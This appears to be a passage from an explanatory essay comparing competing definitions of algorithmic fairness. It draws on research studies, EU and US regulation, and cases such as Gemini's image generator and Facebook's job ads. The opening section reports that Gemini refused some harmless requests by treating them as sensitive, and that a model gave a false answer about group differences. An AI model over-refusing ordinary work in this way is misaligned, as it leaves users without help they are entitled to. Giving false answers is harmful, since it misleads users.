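In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature that generated pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because, Raghavan wrote, people all over the world use Gemini, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because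 it treated them as sensitive.

The first of these faults is overcorrection. Image generators can default to a narrow range of people, and an instruction to vary them makes sense when the request doesn't indicate who should appear. A request for German soldiers in 1943 does indicate this, even though it never mentions race. A rule that makes exceptions only for explicit descriptions, such as "a white veterinarian", will therefore miss this request.

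OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had the same problem. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured it with 756 fact-checked test cases about people in history. Instructions to show diverse people made the model's pictures more varied but less accurate about who had taken part in the events. The paper proposes having a language model recall or look up the historical facts and add them to the request, which made the pictures considerably more accurate while keeping diversity where the facts allowed it. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, using a newer image model.

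### Are these just engineering faults?

A defender of these corrections could say that they were badly built, which is no argument against correcting bias. The Gemini pictures fit that description. Google didn't want them, hardly anyone defended them, and a set of historical test prompts would have exposed the problem before launch. The model that denied women were overrepresented in an occupation fits it too, since its answer was false whatever one thinks about equality. Wang, Phan and colleagues suggest letting models look up such facts.

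Some researchers who train models toward equal treatment now check for this side effect. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) includes 1,121 questions that require a difference between groups and 698 that require equal treatment, and scores the two sets separately. A developer who looked only at the equal-treatment score could mistake a model that ignores all differences for a fair one.

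The filters are harder to classify. Better labels and more varied training data should reduce false alarms about African American English or transgender people. But at any given level of accuracy, someone still has to decide how many harmless posts about Jewish people a website should remove to catch one more hateful post. More testing won't settle that question, or the question of who may use a slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports, from the annotations that Chance and Chang used, that members of the same community disagree about who may use one.

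Handling dialect is partly a technical problem and partly a moral one. An employer can reasonably want standard English in letters to customers, so a model that favors it for that purpose isn't necessarily biased, but nobody has a comparable reason to let dialect affect a prison sentence.

The dispute over affirmative action is about equal treatment itself. A developer takes a side whether they train a model to answer that neither group needs extra effort or to answer "Black Americans". A chatbot can avoid taking a side by explaining both positions, but a moderation filter can't, because it has to do something with each post.

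## Who decides which definition of fairness applies?

In most of the cases so far, whoever built, bought or regulated a system also chose what counted as fair. Amsterdam's officials chose the false positive share as their measure, and Meta agreed on a formula with the US Department of Justice. The people these systems scored or sorted had little say, so some researchers have asked them what they consider fair.

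### What people choose when researchers ask

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find the measure that best matches ordinary people's idea of fairness. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people with their race, sex and true outcome, plus the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. Software chose each question based on the earlier answers, so 20 questions could replace at least 600 random ones.

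| Measure that best fits a participant's answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal overall accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected equal error rates to win for crime and equal accuracy to win for skin cancer. Statistical parity is an odd winner for skin cancer because the disease is far more common among white Americans than Black Americans.

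Participants may have picked the measure that was easiest to see. It is easy to count how many people in each group an algorithm flagged, but working out a false discovery rate takes effort. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a second display that did the calculations. For crime, the choices of 17 of 20 participants still matched statistical parity, but for cancer only 9 of 20 did.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026, *I think this is fair*) gave people much more information and got a different result. Thirty adults without AI training each spent nearly two hours with a credit-scoring model. They chose which features to protect, which fairness measure to apply to each one and how large a gap to tolerate. The researchers analyzed answers from 26 participants.

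None of the 26 participants chose statistical parity. Their most common choice was counterfactual fairness (31 of 128 choices), followed by definitions they made up (28), mostly by combining existing ones. Twenty participants used different measures for different features. On average they protected six features, which often included whether the applicant had given a telephone number and how many dependents they had. Experts who use the same dataset often consider only age, gender and foreign-worker status.

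Participants also set strict limits. For equalized odds between foreign and other workers, they tolerated an average difference of 3.2%, whereas developers commonly accept 10%. The test data covered 200 applicants, too few to check such a limit reliably.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Srivastava and colleagues didn't offer counterfactual fairness as an option, while Luo and colleagues described each measure's strengths and weaknesses. Luo and colleagues also left out four participants who thought fairness meant judging applicants by their ability to repay. That view is close to the single cutoff that Corbett-Davies and Goel defend, so the published results understate support for it.

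Neither study is large enough to show how opinion divides. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 1,193 people about hiring and bail algorithms in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). Participants of all politics and backgrounds approved of an algorithm that treated all groups alike and condemned one that favored historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favored historically mistreated groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. For bail, racial minorities approved of it and the dominant racial group didn't.

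Telling participants that the existing system was unjust didn't change their views of the algorithms. The disagreement seems to come from different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalized, and choosing a formula doesn't settle those differences.

The majority's view may also be a poor guide to fairness when the tool mainly affects a minority. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) makes the broader objection that Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive but assume people are good judges of what is fair.

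### Definitions that travel badly

Most of this research comes from the United States and Europe. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience of social justice work or of marginalized Indian communities. They found that Western fairness methods carry assumptions that often fail in India.

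Some of these assumptions are about which groups matter and which data can serve as proxies. Caste, a ranked identity inherited at birth, matters a great deal in India, but fairness tests rarely cover it. A surname can reveal a person's caste. A postal code is often a weaker proxy than in the United States, because slums and expensive houses may stand side by side. One interviewee pointed out that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

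Fairness measures are also reliable only if each record describes the person it names. In India, women often borrow phones, and male heads of household answer surveys for them. Some women take out loans in a male relative's name to avoid bias in credit scoring. Suppose women repay 90 of 100 loans and men repay 70 of 100. If 40 of the women's repaid loans are in men's names, the records will show that women repaid 50 of 60 (83%) and men 110 of 140 (79%), a gap of about 5 percentage points instead of the real 20.

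Police in eight Indian states used a face-recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias. But Indian film stars are overwhelmingly light-skinned, so the new photographs didn't represent the population either.

India also has its own legal model of fairness. Its constitution allows "reservations", which are quotas for groups such as Dalits (the people treated worst under the caste system) and indigenous tribes. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned reservations as a possible basis for algorithmic fairness. A quota can conflict with statistical parity. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 200 of them belong to a group with a 30% quota. The group gets 30 places, a selection rate of 15%, while everyone else gets 70, a rate of 8.75%. The impact ratio for everyone else is 0.58, so a tool that follows the quota exactly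 would fail the American four-fifths rule.

These interviews record what experts think, not how the Indian public would choose between measures. Direct comparisons between countries are scarce. Sambasivan and colleagues cite an experiment in seven countries, in all of which children came to object to getting less than a peer. Objecting to getting more than a peer was more common in the West. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports early results from a survey in Bangladesh. The respondents were mostly students, and their judgments depended on the likely harm, their own identity and how open the system was.

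Measurements of bias can also change with the language of the test. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested language models on stereotypes in the Indian state of Goa, where a score of 50% means no preference for the stereotype. For caste, the five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% in English. In Konkani, the local language, three of them scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. The models may know too little Konkani to have learned its stereotypes, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean they are fairer in that language.

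### Europe lets the provider choose

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Their developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use. Davis and Schmidt argue in *Standardised bias?* (2025) that it leaves this difficult question of values to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

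The draft standard prEN 18283 opened for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, the draft accepts that a system can't optimize every fairness measure at once. Providers have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They then choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. They record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

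Setting tolerances in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient limit after seeing the results. The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, which could make a large difference for small groups. Suppose the tolerance is a gap of 5 percentage points, and a test on 100 people from each of two groups finds a gap of 2 points. With selection rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true gap could be above 5 and the provider has not shown that the system is within the tolerance. If a test on 10,000 people per group finds the same gap, the margin is 1.4 points and the system passes.

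But the provider still picks the measure. The hiring tool in the first table, which advanced 50% of group A and 32% of group B with equal error rates, would pass under equalized odds but fail under statistical parity with a 5-point tolerance. The draft's official scope, as given in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The draft recommends but does not require testing a system's real-world outcomes, although Amsterdam had to use Smart Check on real applicants to discover that its bias had reversed.

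Napolitano's main complaint is that the people affected can't see any of this. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and applicants have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepts. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit.

Davis and Schmidt argue that AI has so many uses, and fairness depends so much on context, that a single detailed rule would suit few systems, while a rule vague enough to fit them all would give little guidance. That is a good reason to choose fairness measures case by case, but it doesn't explain why the provider should make the choice or why the public shouldn't see it. A regulator could prescribe one measure for hiring tools and another for cancer screening.

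Meeting the standard won't prove that a system is lawful either. In the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the AI Act treats bias as a technical matter of product safety and leaves the definition of discrimination to existing anti-discrimination law.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a law passed in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for the changes. The same law lets more organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary. It doesn't require them to look, as the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows.

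### The United States turns toward intent

US agencies long treated an unjustified gap in outcomes as possible discrimination even when nobody intended it, a principle lawyers call disparate impact. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes how this worked in employment cases. The worker or applicant first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. If the employer answered that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, the worker or applicant could win only by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

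In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order opposing such rules and asking agencies not to enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In its view, the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job.

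The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was dropping its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The employment commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. None of these steps repeals the employment statute, and applicants can still sue on their own.

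A second order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", from July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of distortion, and its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The White House budget office issued instructions for agencies in December 2025.

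Both orders treat bias mainly as unequal treatment or slanted content, whereas earlier practice also counted unequal results. Suppose an employer's tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.7, and the employer retrains it to bring the rates closer together. Retraining lowered the employer's legal risk under the older approach, but under the newer one the original gap may be acceptable, and changing the model because of race could itself be the violation.

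The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for effects alone pressures employers to make decisions based on race, and that the guidelines turned a constitutional guarantee of equal treatment into one of equal outcomes. Civil rights groups condemned the changes. One objection is that a test of intent works poorly for software. The health algorithm that predicted cost disadvantaged Black patients, even though it didn't use race and there is no sign that anyone meant it to harm them. The older rule also let employers keep disparities they could justify. A defender of the new policy could answer that some employers would rather equalize their numbers than risk a trial. The legal arguments don't establish how often that happens.

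### Facebook's job ads

Sometimes a company and its regulators apply different definitions to the same facts. The campaign group Global Witness investigated job ads on Facebook that didn't target either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, Facebook showed ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025.

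Meta rejected the French ruling, arguing that its algorithms only try to reach the people most interested in an ad, just as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. Meta can argue this without disputing the figures. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men use the site, and the algorithm predicts that 186 of the women and 14 of the men will click on an ad for a teaching job. If Facebook shows the ad to those 200 people, 93% of the audience is female. This result is fair by Meta's definition because everyone with the same predicted interest is treated the same, but unfair by the regulators' definition because men are much less likely to hear about the job.

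The magazine comparison is imperfect because anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a man on Facebook can't ask for teaching ads he never saw. Predictions of interest also come from past behavior, which partly reflects who already does each job.

In the United States, Meta has accepted a different definition for some ads. Its housing settlement there generally allows a variance of up to 10%. Under the same formula, the French teaching ads would have a variance of 43% if half the eligible audience were women. Meta says it aims for interest in France and corrects the resulting audience in the United States, so legal pressure shaped the US definition more than any technical limit did.

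### Can the choice be made legitimate?

People who object to leaving the choice with companies usually propose some mix of participation, published reasons and a right to contest decisions. There is little evidence on how well these work.

The study by Luo and colleagues suggests that ordinary people can help choose a definition of fairness. But nine of the 26 participants said that understanding the measures took a lot of time and effort, and 10 changed their priorities during the study. No lender used their definitions, so the study can't show whether participation would make lending fairer or applicants more willing to accept a refusal.

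Someone also has to combine the answers. Suppose three representatives rank three measures as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative 1 | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
| Representative 2 | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Statistical parity |
| Representative 3 | Predictive parity | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |

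Two of the three voters prefer statistical parity to equalized odds, two prefer equalized odds to predictive parity, and two prefer predictive parity to statistical parity. Each measure loses a head-to-head vote against one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine which measure wins.

Participants may also lack the power to change much. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to remove age from Smart Check but couldn't persuade it to stop the project. Organized groups can comment on European standards, and the trade union confederation ETUC sent proposals on an early draft of prEN 18283, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. Job applicants and welfare recipients seldom have an organization with the staff to do this.

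Amsterdam's experience offers some evidence in favor of publishing the reasons for choosing a fairness measure. Because the city explained its choice and shared its code, journalists could compare that measure with others. This didn't produce agreement, but it let outsiders argue about the actual choice. Making the European bias profiles public would let them do the same for hiring and credit tools.

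A right to contest is harder to use. The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. From such an explanation, a rejected applicant might learn that her short work history counted against her, but not that the tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, because that disparity is only visible across many cases.

Groups can sometimes do what individuals can't. Several of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that social audits and work with civil society had improved accountability in India. Campaigners there also hold public hearings to check official data against residents' accounts. The interviewees' testimony comes from supporters of the method, and nobody has compared the method with an alternative. The method also depends on access to evidence. Global Witness could investigate Facebook's ads from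 outside, but a campaign group can't run a bank's credit model on thousands of applicants unless the bank or a regulator lets it.
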